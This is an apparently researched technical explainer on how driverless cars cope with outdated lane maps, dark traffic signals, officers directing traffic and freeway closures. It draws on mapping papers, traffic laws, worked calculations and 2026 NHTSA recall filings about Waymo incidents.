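If the errors in *RTMap* were normally distributed, its averages would correspond to standard deviations of about 0.16 metres with filtering and 0.20 without. In this calculation, the larger deviation makes crossing a boundary roughly a hundred times more likely. Real errors include more large mistakes than a normal distribution predicts, so the smallest probabilities are too low.

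### When the new layout differs from the old one

Road crews often change the lanes when they repave a road. One scene in Lambert and Hays's data set shows a three-lane road that had become a two-lane road. Until the new lines are painted, a car has little besides traffic and temporary markings with which to detect such a change.

The car can still update its estimate of the lane layout as vehicles go by. Suppose, for illustration, that it gives the new two-lane layout a probability of only 10%, and that each passing vehicle takes a path four times as likely under the new layout as under the old. The probability rises to 64% after two vehicles and 88% after three. If the second and third vehicles were following the first, their paths would add much less evidence, and the car should wait for more.

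Some marks on the road can be mistaken for lane lines. When a crew grinds off a painted line, a visible strip often remains. Lambert and Hays's opening figure shows faint dark strips where the old paint was. Sealed cracks are also long, thin and different in colour from the asphalt, and they can shine like paint in low sun. Lidar helps distinguish both from lane paint because they usually lack the glass beads that make the paint bright.

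A car can use shape to tell cracks from lane markings, because cracks tend to wander and rarely run parallel to the kerb at a lane's width from each other. This doesn't work for the strips left where old markings were ground off, since they still have the shape and spacing of lane markings. The strips also match the old map, so a car that counted the strips and the map as independent evidence of the same lane would become more confident in the wrong layout.

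Temporary markings can look wrong even when they are correct. In Germany, yellow lines mark a temporary layout and take priority over the white ones, while in the United States a yellow line normally separates traffic going in opposite directions. A model trained in one country could misread road works in the other. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models reason about driving in different countries, includes a Chinese work zone where cones and old lane markings are both visible. The expected response is to follow the temporary markings.

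To train models for these differences, Xie and colleagues built a simulator that can swap the signs, barriers and paint colours to match six international standards. One of its layouts shifts the lanes sideways through an S-bend without closing any, so the car has to follow the temporary lines and ignore the usual ones. They also recorded 32 kilometres of real driving, mostly through a 6–7 kilometre construction corridor, once by day and once by night. The layout changed slightly in the week or so between the two recordings, so a map made on the first visit would have been out of date on the second.

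The tests on real recordings cover detecting objects and planning a path around them. The data has no reference lane map, so the results don't show how often a system would choose the correct lane lines.

### Following a stored map or building a new one

A car can avoid errors from outdated maps through online map building, in which a learned model draws the lanes as the car drives. The model converts the camera images into a view of the road from above and then predicts lane boundaries, road edges and pedestrian crossings as lines on that view. But where the paint is gone, the model has to find the lanes in images that show no markings, and *ReSMap* (2026) notes that the visual evidence gets sparser and less reliable with distance.

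*ReSMap* therefore adds satellite images, as a guide in normal conditions and as a back-up when the car's sensors degrade. The images would be less useful on a newly repaved street, since they would probably still show the old lines.

Most recent work combines the two approaches by giving the model an existing map along with the sensor data. *M3TR* (2024) argues that maps go out of date piece by piece, so a car can keep the parts that are still correct and rebuild the rest. The difficulty is knowing which parts are still correct. *Uni-PrevPredMap* (Peng et al., 2025) warns that methods developed with accurate, complete maps may perform substantially worse when the map is neither, and that even a well-maintained map can be wrong at any given moment.

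A stored map helps a lot when it is mostly correct. Wild, Valencia and Jensfelt (2025), in *ArgoTweak*, trained a model with and without one. The model's average precision, a score out of 100 for finding the right map elements in the right places, was 39.4 with cameras alone and 77.7 when it also had an old map.

*RTMap* shows a similar pattern when cars build the map themselves over repeated trips. On straight roads, the best of three comparison methods scored 39.9%, while *RTMap* scored 45.6% on the second pass and 57.6% on the third. On turns, the corresponding scores were 28.0%, 45.5% and 55.4%.

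Neither score guarantees that a car could stay between the lines. For lanes, *ArgoTweak* averages the results at tolerances of 1, 2 and 3 metres, all wider than the 0.75-metre margin in the example above. *RTMap* uses 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres.

### Tests on streets that really changed

A high overall score can also hide how a system performs where the map is wrong, because most of any map is right. Studying this requires recordings of real changes, which are hard to collect. Lambert and Hays searched thousands of hours of driving by a fleet of autonomous vehicles in six American cities and produced 1,043 recordings, of which more than 200 contained a real change to the lanes or crossings. They estimated that about 7 in every 1,000 map squares, each 30 metres across, changed within five months in Pittsburgh, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 in Palo Alto. The estimates cover permanent changes to city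 streets, so they leave out highways and most road works.

Researchers drew the mapped lanes and crossings as they should appear from the front camera, combined the drawing with the real image, and trained a network to judge whether the two matched. They had too few real mismatches for training, so they made artificial ones by editing correct maps, for instance by deleting a white line or adding a cycle lane, and saved the real ones for testing.

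The best of Lambert and Hays's main models was right 84% of the time on artificial changes and 72.3% on real ones, averaged over changed and unchanged scenes. Guessing would score 50%. The model caught 67% of the changed scenes and wrongly flagged 22% of the unchanged ones. Lambert and Hays also estimated that a vehicle meets a changed square about once in 18,000. At that rate, very roughly one alarm in 6,000 would be real. They concluded that the method was still far too inaccurate to use on a vehicle.

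Later methods tested on the same data have not solved the problem. *RTMap*, tested only on added and removed crossings, scored 57.4%, compared with 54.1% for the earlier method on that task. *RTMap* detected just under half of the changes.

Once the car detects a change, it also needs a correct new map. *Mind the map!* (2023) pointed out that the data set recorded whether the old map still fitted but didn't include the new one, so researchers couldn't use it to test whether a model had redrawn the lanes correctly. *ArgoTweak* fills this gap. Wild and colleagues drew correct new maps for 111 recordings of real changes and made a separate training set by hand, making realistic changes to other maps.

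Their full model scored 78.5 for average precision on the parts of the map that hadn't changed and 14.0 on the parts that had. For changes to lane markings, it scored 6.3. It correctly judged whether a scene contained a given type of change 64.6% of the time on average, and 61.0% of the time for markings. Guessing would again score 50%.

These numbers suggest the model mostly learned to copy the old map. That would work well on a repaved street where the crew plans to repaint the same lanes. The model would often reproduce the old lanes even where they have moved, and the car would have little warning that they were wrong.

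Earlier research used artificial changes that made change-detection models look better than they were. When Wild and colleagues trained a model on changes generated by fixed rules, its detection accuracy was 36 percentage points lower on the real test than on the artificial one. When they trained it on changes they made by hand, the gap was 3.5 points. Realistic training data therefore makes the test results much more trustworthy, though the results are still poor.

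## Crossing an intersection when the signals are dark

During a power cut, the car's map is still correct, but there is no light to show whose turn it is. Once the car infers that the signal really is dark, it needs a rule for sharing the intersection, which depends on where the car is.

### What the law requires

The California handbook's advice to stop at a dark signal and then go cautiously matches section 21800 of the state's Vehicle Code, which Humboldt County reproduces. The driver must also yield to any vehicle that has already entered the intersection from a different highway, according to California Vehicle Code's *Right-of-Way*. If two vehicles enter at the same time, the driver yields to a vehicle on the right. Under an exception in the California Code, a driver on a road that ends at the intersection, like the stem of a T-junction, yields to anyone on the road that continues.

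Because of this exception, the rules for dark signals differ slightly from those for stop signs. Suppose a car heading north up the stem of a T-junction arrives at the same time as a car heading east along the road across the top. With stop signs on every approach, the northbound car would go first because it is on the other car's right. With dark signals, the eastbound car goes first. A planner that stored only "treat as a four-way stop" would wrongly give the northbound car priority.

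Section 21800 doesn't mention order of arrival. Taking turns in that order is a custom that fits the law, because the first driver to stop is usually the first to enter the intersection.

Britain has a looser rule. Rule 176 of *The Official Highway Code* tells drivers to treat failed lights as an unmarked junction and proceed with great care. The rule doesn't require everyone to stop, and neither road has priority at an unmarked junction, so a driver can't count on cross traffic stopping.

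Some American rules are closer to Britain's than to California's. In Oregon, the City of Portland's *16.70.570 Inoperative Electric Traffic Control Signals* makes a dark intersection an uncontrolled one unless officials have put up another traffic control device. A developer would also have to check how this city rule fits with state law. Connecticut had no regulation requiring drivers to stop at a dark signal when CCM (2021), an association of the state's towns and cities, wrote a bulletin on the subject. Towns had asked whether to put out temporary stop signs. CCM warned that if the signs were still there when the power came back, a car could face a stop sign and a green light together.

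States that require a stop also differ on when the requirement applies. Colorado Revised Statutes' *When signals are inoperative or malfunctioning* extends the stop-sign rules to a signal stuck on red or yellow for several cycles, so a driverless car there has to count cycles as well as check for unlit signals. Florida Senate's *Vehicle approaching intersection in which traffic lights are inoperative* (2009) has a separate clause for intersections where only some of the lights have failed. It requires a driver facing a failed light to stop, but cross traffic may still have a green light and no reason to slow down.

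The rules can also change at short notice. Michigan used to apply ordinary right of way at dark signals instead of a four-way stop, according to *Michigan*, a report on the new law by the local radio station WCRZ. *Senate Bill No. 521* (Michigan Senate, 2017) changed the procedure and took immediate effect as Public Act 109 of 2018.

A car that operates in several jurisdictions therefore has to store, for each one, what counts as a failed signal, whether drivers must stop, who goes first in a tie, which exceptions apply and the date from which the rules are valid. It then uses its location to select the right set. The car could simplify its own behaviour by stopping at every dark signal, but it would still need the local rules to predict what other drivers will do.

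### Taking a turn

The car first has to stop in the right place. The California DMV handbook tells drivers at a stop sign to stop before the crosswalk or at the limit line, or before the intersection if there is neither. Gentle braking at 2.5 metres per second squared takes about 34 metres to stop a car travelling at 13 metres a second. The car therefore has to recognise the dark signal at least that far before the stopping point, or brake harder than the driver behind expects.

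The software then records the order of arrival by giving each vehicle at the front of a lane a time stamp when it stops, and deletes the entry once the vehicle has crossed. The next vehicle in that lane gets its own time stamp when it reaches the line, so a queue of ten cars doesn't take ten turns in a row. The software may be able to tell which of two vehicles stopped first when they arrive a tenth of a second apart, but the drivers can't, so it should treat such close arrivals as a tie.

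When its turn comes, the car checks for pedestrians and for vehicles still crossing, including any that went out of turn. The pedestrian signals are probably dark too, so people may step out at any moment. If the way is clear, the car edges forward at walking pace. This shows other drivers that it intends to go and can give its sensors a view past a parked van at the corner.

The car must then commit or abort, and it has little time to choose. Suppose the first lane of cross traffic begins 6 metres beyond the stop line, and the car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and can brake at 4. After d metres, the square of its speed is 2 × 2 × d, so it needs this distance to stop:

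braking distance = (2 × 2 × d) / (2 × 4) = d/2

The car has 6 metres in which to start braking and stop before it reaches the cross traffic. Its braking distance is half the distance it has already travelled, so it must brake within the first 4 metres. It covers those 4 metres in two seconds, and any delay in reacting leaves less time to decide. After that, braking would leave the car standing in the path of cross traffic, so continuing is usually safer.

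A driverless car starting from a standstill takes five seconds to complete a 25-metre crossing, a distance that includes the car's own length. A vehicle on the cross street that doesn't slow down covers 65 metres in that time. Before starting, the car needs a clear view at least that far along the cross street, or good evidence that approaching vehicles will stop.

### When four cars arrive together

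If three cars reach a crossroads together from different directions, one of them has nobody on its right and can go first. If a fourth car arrives at the same time from the remaining direction, every driver must yield to someone on the right, so nobody moves if everyone follows the rule exactly. The tie rule in section 21800 covers two vehicles and doesn't resolve this.

Hogan describes drivers nodding or waving to each other to settle who goes first when the lights are down. ICFF's *If signals are not functioning, proceed with caution as if it's a 4-way stop*, a page of driving advice, says there is no good rule of thumb for four cars arriving at once and recommends waiting for the most aggressive driver to move. This fails if all four drivers wait. A driverless car can't nod, and it may not be able to see another driver nod through a dark windscreen.

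A planner can break the tie by waiting for a random time and then starting to edge forward. Suppose that all four cars do this, each choosing a delay between 0 and T seconds, and that the others need δ seconds to notice that one has moved. The first car gets away cleanly if its delay is at least δ shorter than the next shortest:

P(clean start) = (1 − δ/T)⁴

If four cars each wait a random time between 0 and T seconds, with all times equally likely, the probability that the first car starts at least half a second before the others is only 32% when T is 2. It rises to 59% when T is 4 and 77% when T is 8. The longer range adds little delay, because the first car waits T/5 seconds on average, or 1.6 seconds when T is 8. If two cars start together, both stop and draw new delays.

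Randomness matters most when the cars have the same software. Four cars with identical planners and a fixed two-second delay would all start together, all stop, and then repeat the cycle. Human drivers vary in their patience, so a driverless car facing three of them can usually wait a moment and see who goes. Only one car has to move to break the deadlock. Once the northbound car goes, a southbound car going straight can cross at the same time, and the other two can follow.

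### Planning around another driver's reaction

The simplest planners predict where everyone else will go and then find a path that avoids them. At a dark intersection, this can make the car wait too long, because the planner doesn't account for how the car's actions affect what other drivers do. A planner that models negotiation estimates how another driver would respond to each action the car could take.

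Game theory can describe the problem. Suppose a car and one other driver are on crossing paths, and each can go or wait. The table gives illustrative scores for how each outcome affects the car, where higher is worse. If both go, both have to brake hard.

| | Other driver waits | Other driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Car waits** | 2 | 1 |
| **Car goes** | 0 | 10 |

If the other driver goes with probability q, the average loss from going is 10q and the average loss from waiting is 2(1 − q) + q, or 2 − q. Going is better when q is below 2/11, about 18%. If both drivers face the same losses and reason the same way, and no rule settles whose turn it is, they are in equilibrium when each goes about 18% of the time. Neither would then move in about two-thirds of rounds. A right-of-way rule is useful because both drivers then know which of them should wait.

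The car can also learn q by watching. Suppose it starts at 50%, then edges forward and sees whether the other vehicle stays still. A driver who is waiting stays still for a given second with probability 0.9, and one who intends to go does so with probability 0.2. After one still second, Bayes' rule gives:

q = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.18

That is right at the threshold. After a second still second, q falls to about 5% and the car should go.

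The car's hesitancy therefore depends on the penalties the engineers choose. If they raised the penalty for both vehicles going at once from 10 to 1,000, the car would need to see the other vehicle stay still for five seconds before going. The calculation includes no penalty for waiting to gather this information, but another driver may take the long pause as an invitation to go. If the engineers instead overestimate how readily people yield, the car will push in. The probabilities are also doubtful in practice, because a driver looking at a phone stays very still and may then go without looking up.

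### Where taking turns breaks down

At a four-way intersection with three lanes on each approach, twelve vehicles can be at the front of their lanes at once, too many for a driver to remember the order in which they arrived. A driverless car can track the order if its sensors have a clear view, but a truck in the next lane can hide most of the cross street. Even the full order is of little use if the drivers nearby are following a simpler rule. They may move in groups, with the front vehicles from one approach crossing together. The planner then has to work out which group is moving and whether its own lane is part of it. A car turning left must still give way to oncoming traffic that started at the same time.

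Pedestrians can hold a car at the line for much longer. A working signal gathers them into groups and then stops them, whereas at a dark one they may arrive in a steady trickle. If they arrive at random at a rate of λ a second, and the car needs a gap of g seconds, its average wait is:

W = (e^(λg) − λg − 1) / λ

If a car needs a six-second gap and one pedestrian arrives every four seconds on average, the wait is about 8 seconds. The wait rises to 32 seconds with one pedestrian every two seconds, and to more than six and a half minutes with one every second. A car that waits passively for a full gap will seem broken on a busy downtown corner, even though every decision to wait was correct. Human drivers edge forward until somebody pauses. A driverless car can do the same only if it moves slowly enough to stop almost at once.

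Some drivers don't stop at all. In Star Tribune's *Traffic lights out?*, a reader in St. Paul, Minnesota, was surprised by how many people drove straight through dark signals after a storm. DriveSmartBC's *Traffic Lights Not Working*, from British Columbia, advises drivers not to expect others to stop and suggests that people get too little practice. Confusion about the rule may contribute. Before Michigan changed its law, the state police in Detroit told drivers that a dark signal was not a four-way stop, while other state police gave different advice, according to WKFR's *Even The Michigan State Police Can't Agree on What to Do at a Broken Stoplight*. Two drivers could each have followed official advice and still collided. These reports are anecdotes, so they don't show how often drivers fail to stop.

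A planner can test whether an approaching vehicle is likely to stop by calculating how hard it would have to brake. For a vehicle at speed v and distance s from its stop line, the required deceleration is:

a = v² / (2s)

A vehicle approaching at 13 metres per second must brake at about 2.8 metres per second squared to stop at the line from 30 metres away, which is ordinary braking. From 15 metres away, it must brake at 5.6 metres per second squared, which most drivers would reserve for an emergency. If the vehicle still hasn't slowed at 15 metres, the driverless car should assume it won't stop, regardless of whose turn it is.

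Even when everyone behaves well, a dark intersection carries much less traffic. As a rough example, at a crossroads with one lane on each approach, a green light releases about one car every two seconds. If each approach has green 45% of the time, 810 cars an hour can cross from each. If the signals are dark and opposing cars cross in pairs, one pair every four seconds, the four approaches together handle 1,800 cars an hour, or 450 each. When 600 cars an hour arrive on each approach, the working signal has ample capacity, but with the signals dark, each queue grows by 150 cars in an hour, about a kilometre of traffic at 7 metres per car.

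Hesitation makes this worse for everyone. If one pair in ten took an extra four seconds to start, the total would fall from 1,800 to about 1,640 cars an hour. Long queues also reach back to the next intersection, where they can block cars that aren't headed for the first one.

### When an officer directs traffic

Police often direct traffic at large intersections during a power cut, and the car must then follow their directions instead of the order of arrival. California Vehicle Code's *Section 21462* (2020) requires drivers to obey the traffic signal unless a police or traffic officer directs otherwise, so an officer can also send a car through a working red light. New York State Senate's *Traffic-control signals; malfunction* (2014) requires a stop at a failed signal except when a police officer directs the driver to proceed. In Colorado, the stop-sign rules apply only until an officer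 takes control or the signal works again.

The car has to decide whether a person directing traffic is an officer, which vehicles each gesture is for and whether the instruction still applies. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if someone who isn't a police officer waves it through a red light. Under the California section, a bystander's wave doesn't override the signal, but a car that ignored everyone without a recognisable uniform could miss a traffic officer in a plain jacket.

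Obeying an officer can also surprise drivers behind the car. In January 2026, a Waymo approaching a green light in Los Angeles began to slow for a uniformed officer directing traffic while standing partly in the road. NHTSA's *Report 30270-13664* (2026) records a collision with an SUV and gives the Waymo's speed as zero.

The collision behind recall 26E087 happened on 8 May 2026, at an intersection where officers were directing traffic by hand. According to the summary of Waymo's filing in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the robotaxi stopped when an officer signalled it to. Cross traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

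One of Waymo's crash reports probably describes the same event, although the public copy withholds the exact day. In NHTSA's *Report 30270-14977* (2026), a driverless Waymo was travelling west in Austin, Texas, at about 10 in the morning when it reached an intersection where police were directing traffic. It stopped, waited for cross traffic to clear and went. A southbound car then entered at an officer's direction. The Waymo slowed to yield, and the front left of the other car hit its front right. The report gives the Waymo's speed as 8 miles an hour and lists no injuries, but both vehicles needed towing. It also classifies the situation as within the car's operational design domain.

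On that account, the Waymo stopped, let the cross traffic go and entered when the way looked clear, which is roughly what a driver should do at a four-way stop. Its mistake was to do this while an officer's order to stay put was still in force. Neither account mentions whether the signals were dark, but the Waymo had to wait either way.

The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo began sending out new software in mid-September, about four months after the crash. The Straits Times reports that the company finished the update on 6 November and filed the recall on 19 November. AutoSpies attributes the late filing partly to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control.

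The crash suggests that the car must retain an instruction while the person who gave it is out of sight. Tracking software can already keep estimating the position of a pedestrian who walks behind a van. It can also record the officer's order, the lane it applied to and what would end it.

A rough calculation shows how much a car loses by forgetting. Suppose that officers hold a line of traffic for 30 seconds on average, and that they are equally likely to release it at any moment, however long they have already held it. The probability that the order still stands after the officer has been hidden for t seconds is:

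P = e^(−t/30)

After a passing truck has blocked the car's view for four seconds, the probability that an earlier instruction to stop still applies is 88%. A system that checks only the current camera frame for instructions behaves as if that probability were zero. Even after a minute, the probability is 14%, far too high for the car to enter the intersection just because time has passed.

But the car can't obey the stop order indefinitely, or it will remain stopped after the officer has left. Good reasons to release the order include the same officer or a colleague waving the car on, or a clear view of the intersection showing that the police have left and the signal is working. Movement in the car's own lane on both sides of the hidden officer is weaker evidence, since those drivers may be making the same mistake. An empty intersection is not evidence that the car may go, because officers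 stop traffic to keep the intersection clear for someone else. If the view stays blocked, the car can ask remote assistance for confirmation.

Waymo's cars have stopped correctly and then left too soon before. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus, then moved off while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The cause may be different, since a bus's lights are often in plain view. But in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update meant to fix this had failed, and The Straits Times reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update. Having the new hand-signal software on every car is therefore only weak evidence that the cars will wait for the officer.

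## Recognising closed ramps and lanes and choosing another route

A driverless car has to recognise a closed freeway ramp or lane early enough to respond safely, usually by driving past the exit and finding another way. It reaches the cones at 100 km/h, while its map still shows the ramp or lane as open. It can't wait at a stop line, as it can at a dark intersection when it is unsure about an officer's instructions.

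### How crews and police mark a closure

The first evidence of a closure is often a road sign. Software can easily read "RAMP CLOSED", but where two exits are close together it also has to work out which ramp the sign is for. Crews sometimes leave signs standing between shifts, covered or turned away from traffic, and a car that read a half-covered sign would avoid an open ramp.

Cones mark the boundary of the closed area, but they can stand far apart. Where cones slant across a lane to close it, American guidance allows a gap in feet equal to the speed limit in miles per hour, and it allows twice that along the closed lane. At 65 miles an hour, those gaps are about 20 metres and 40 metres, and one missing cone widens the 40-metre gap to 80. The software has to join the cones into a line and treat that line as the edge of the road.

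The car also has to detect the cones that mark a closed ramp or lane. If a lidar's beams are a tenth of a degree apart, they are 26 centimetres apart at a distance of 150 metres. A cone 70 centimetres tall and 30 centimetres wide at the base would return about three points at that distance, and these could as easily come from litter.

An arrow board is a panel of lamps, usually on a trailer, that flashes an arrow towards the open lanes. If it flashes once every two seconds, a car at 100 km/h travels 56 metres in one cycle, and a single camera frame may show the panel dark. The panel can also flash a general warning pattern that doesn't require a lane change, so the software has to observe at least one full cycle.

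Solid barriers are easier to detect but harder to interpret, because crews often place them beside open lanes to protect the workers behind them. Crews also leave openings for their own trucks. On a street without lane markings, a driverless car can use the vehicles in front to help locate the lanes, but if it followed a works truck through one of these openings, it would end up among the workers.

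Police cars are similarly ambiguous. A police car parked across a ramp closes it, but one on the shoulder next to the ramp, with the same lights flashing, may be there for a flat tyre.

### What a car can do in 80 metres

Suppose a car in the right-hand through lane plans to leave at the next exit. It is travelling at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, and recognises a line of cones across the ramp when they are 80 metres ahead. It will reach them in 2.9 seconds. Braking at 3 metres per second squared, which is firm but not an emergency stop, it would need this distance to stop:

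v² / (2a) = 27.8² / (2 × 3) ≈ 129 metres

The table shows how the result changes with the distance at which the car recognises the closure, assuming that it brakes at once.

| Closure recognised at | Time at 100 km/h | Speed on reaching the cones |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 1.4 s | 83 km/h |
| 80 m | 2.9 s | 61 km/h |
| 120 m | 4.3 s | 26 km/h |
| 160 m | 5.8 s | Stops about 31 m short |

Stopping at a closed ramp is a poor choice even when there is room, because the through lane is open and drivers behind expect the car to keep moving. The October 2025 crash on US 101 happened as drivers steered around a stopped Waymo.

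Swerving is no better, because the car would have to accelerate sharply sideways and would have almost no time to check whether the other lane was clear. If the car moves sideways by one 3.6-metre lane in a smooth S-shaped path lasting T seconds, its peak sideways acceleration is 2π × 3.6 / T². That is 0.9 metres per second squared for a five-second lane change and 2.7 for one completed in 2.9 seconds.

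Staying in the lane and missing the exit requires no sudden manoeuvre at all.

A car already in the exit lane can't carry on, but it will probably have slowed down. At 70 km/h it needs 63 metres to stop at the same braking rate, so 80 metres is just enough. It should merge back if there is a gap and otherwise stop before the cones. A sign 800 metres before the exit would have given it 29 seconds' warning, so most of the benefit comes from reading the earlier signs.

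### Taking the next exit

Once the car determines that the ramp is closed, the cones should override the map for that ramp. The car can still use the rest of the map to find its position. It cancels its turn signal, stays in its lane and reports the closure to the route-planning software. That software stores the road network as a set of links, so it can remove the ramp, search again and send back a new route.

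The detour usually takes little time. If the next exit is 3 kilometres further on, the car reaches it in under two minutes and can drive back on city streets at 30 km/h in another six.

The new route must also stay within the car's operational design domain. Hogan asks what happens if police direct a robotaxi onto an alternate route that leads to a highway it isn't allowed to use. A closed ramp raises the same problem if the next exit leads out of the service area. Route planning can reduce this risk by checking, before the car joins the freeway, that there is at least one usable exit beyond the planned one.

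The last step is to warn the other cars in the fleet. A useful report includes the ramp's name, the time, an image and an expiry time, because crews often reopen a ramp by morning. Since one mistaken report could send thousands of cars around an open exit, the fleet could respond in two stages. After a first report, cars could check the ramp more carefully and choose another if the detour adds little time. Once a second car or a person confirms the closure, the fleet could remove the ramp from every route.

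### Closures announced in advance

A car should know about planned closures before it reaches them. On 23 April 2026, Arizona's transport department announced that it would close northbound State Route 51 in Phoenix between Indian School Road and Glendale Avenue from 9 p.m. on Friday to 5 a.m. on Monday (ADOT, 2026). The notice also listed closed on-ramps at McDowell and Thomas roads. The crew was removing the surface asphalt, so the road would lack its old lane lines after the closure.

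People can read that notice, but a fleet needs the same facts in a form that software can match to a map, which a work-zone feed supplies. The common American format is the Work Zone Data Exchange, which the US Department of Transportation helped develop. Each record can give the road, the direction, the start and end times and the status of each lane, and can mark the times and positions as estimated or verified.

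Road authorities choose whether to publish a feed, and published records can be wrong. Crews start late, finish early or move the cones during the night. A small location error can attach a closure to the wrong carriageway or a neighbouring ramp. Crashes and police operations close lanes with no notice.

A listed closure is a good reason to avoid a ramp, but the car can't assume that an unlisted ramp is open, because even a good feed can leave out some closures. If 3,900 cars each pass ten ramps a day and one ramp in 500 is closed, for example, the fleet meets 78 closed ramps a day. A feed that lists 90% of them leaves about eight that the cars must recognise for themselves.

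California's 2026 rules add a faster way to redirect cars in emergencies. Officials can electronically ask a company to direct its cars, within two minutes, to leave or avoid an area, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A car at 100 km/h covers 3.3 kilometres in two minutes, so it could reach the closure before receiving the instruction.

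### Thirteen incidents in spring 2026

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to the public in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. At an event covered in Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master". Pierre Kreitmann, a Waymo engineering director, said at the event that collisions are more severe at freeway speed and that construction and police activity can be different on freeways.

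The first incidents in the federal record came five months later. NHTSA's amended filing for recall 26E035 lists one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April, all in Phoenix. In these incidents, Waymos drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway work zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes to improve the cars' awareness of closures.

The filing doesn't name the ramps. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* describes them as on-ramps, which fits the filing, since a car taking an off-ramp would have been leaving the freeway. The incidents happened on a Saturday and a Sunday. ADOT's notice for the following weekend lists closed on-ramps, but it doesn't show which ramps were involved in the earlier incidents.

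If the ramps were on-ramps, the cars probably had enough time to avoid them. A car approaching from a city street at 50 km/h can stop in 32 metres with the same firm braking, or stay on the street. The cars seem more likely to have failed to detect the signs than to have detected them too late.

On 18 May, seven Waymos in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Elliot Slade was riding from San Mateo to San Francisco that month when his Waymo entered a work zone. He told CBS News, in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, that the lanes were merging, he could see construction signs and police lights, and the car sped up. Police chased it until it left the highway for a residential neighbourhood. CBS News doesn't connect his ride to the seven in the recall filing. Slade was judging the speed as a passenger,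 but the recall also describes cars driving "at speed" in construction zones.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles, all with the fifth generation of its automated driving system. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June. By 29 June, according to NHTSA, every vehicle able to drive without a human had new software that recognised work zones better, gave them more priority over other freeway hazards and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also changed how it identified planned closures and allowed remote assistance to do more if a car entered one.

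Twelve of the thirteen incidents happened on two days. If the cars on each day had met the same closure, a warning after that day's first incident could have prevented as many as ten of the others. But a car that fails to recognise a work zone cannot report it, so the warning would have had to come from a passenger, the police or a remote assistant.

### How a wrong priority sends a car between cones

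NHTSA's filing gives two possible causes. The car wrongly prioritised avoiding other dangers on the freeway, or it didn't recognise the work zone. Both could apply at once, but they are separate faults, because a car with the first may enter a lane it knows is closed. The filing doesn't specify how many of the seven Bay Area cars had each fault, but it says the Phoenix cars didn't recognise the closure signs.

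A simple planner shows how either fault can produce the same path. It adds up penalties for each candidate path and picks the lowest total:

cost = 100r + wp + 0.5t

Here r is the probability of hitting another vehicle, p is the probability that the path enters a closed lane, the weight w is the penalty for entering one, and t is the delay in seconds. All the numbers are invented, and Waymo's planner is certainly more complicated.

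The car is next to a line of cones, and slower traffic is merging ahead. If it brakes and stays behind, it has a 4% chance of a collision and loses six seconds, for a total penalty of 7 (4 for the collision risk and 3 for the delay). If it drives between the cones into the empty lane, its chance of hitting another vehicle falls to 0.5% and it loses no time, so the total is 0.5 plus the closure penalty.

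| Penalty for a closed lane (w) | Probability that the lane is closed (p) | Cost of entering | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 5.0 | Enters |
| 50 | 0.90 | 45.5 | Stays |
| 50 | 0.05 | 3.0 | Enters |
| 200 | 0.05 | 10.5 | Stays |

In the first row, the car assigns a 90% probability to the lane being closed, but the penalty is too low to keep it out. In the third row, the penalty is high enough to keep the car out of a lane it recognises as closed, but it has misclassified the cones as something harmless. A witness would see the same thing in both cases. Engineers could tell them apart from the car's logs, and would need to, because a better cone detector would not fix the first failure.

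The planner repeats the same comparison several times a second and may keep choosing the closed lane after the car has entered it. Leaving means crossing the cones again into dense traffic, while the closed lane ahead looks empty. This would fit Waymo's description of the defect in its November recall, which The Straits Times paraphrases as saying that a car may enter "and continue driving in" a closed freeway lane.

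Raising the penalty far enough stops the car from entering in both of the table's cases, but it can also stop the car from avoiding a crash. Suppose a lorry swerves towards the car, and staying in the lane carries an 80% chance of a collision. Staying then has a total penalty of 80. With w at 200, entering a lane that is 90% likely to be closed has a total penalty of 180.5, so the planner would keep the car in its lane despite the probable crash. With w at 50, the total penalty for entering is 45.5, so the car would change lanes and escape. A single fixed weight handles these cases badly. Alternatively, a rule could let the car enter a closed lane only to avoid an imminent collision, and require it to brake hard once there. This is still risky if a parked truck hides people working behind it.

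Other recalls may involve similar conflicts between reasonable aims. NHTSA's report on the cars that moved off too soon near school buses mentions features designed to avoid impeding priority vehicles, which may explain the early starts. In NHTSA's flood recall, cars slowed but didn't stop for flooded lanes on fast roads, possibly because their software gave too much weight to the danger of stopping.

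### The autumn incidents and the freeway ban

After the June fix, Waymo counted eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November, as Rivers reports. The last three came three days after the company had narrowed its freeway operation so that its cars would encounter fewer closures, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). In all three, cars drove through sections that crews had marked off with cones. The restriction may have failed because it depended on the company knowing where the closures were.

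Eleven incidents in 40 days is close to the spring rate of thirteen in 38, which shows that the new software was far from a sufficient fix. It may still have had some effect, because the fleet had grown, the number of freeway miles in each period isn't public, and the June filing refers to "other events" beyond the thirteen it lists.

In one of the autumn cases, three Waymos entered the same active closure on US 101 near Burlingame. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) dates this to 5 November, but KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026), published on 17 November, places it in the previous week. If KQED is right, these could be the three cars from 9 November.

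The Waymo tried to pass the rolling road block on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, on 6 November according to Potter. Rivers reports that it briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past, and Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down.

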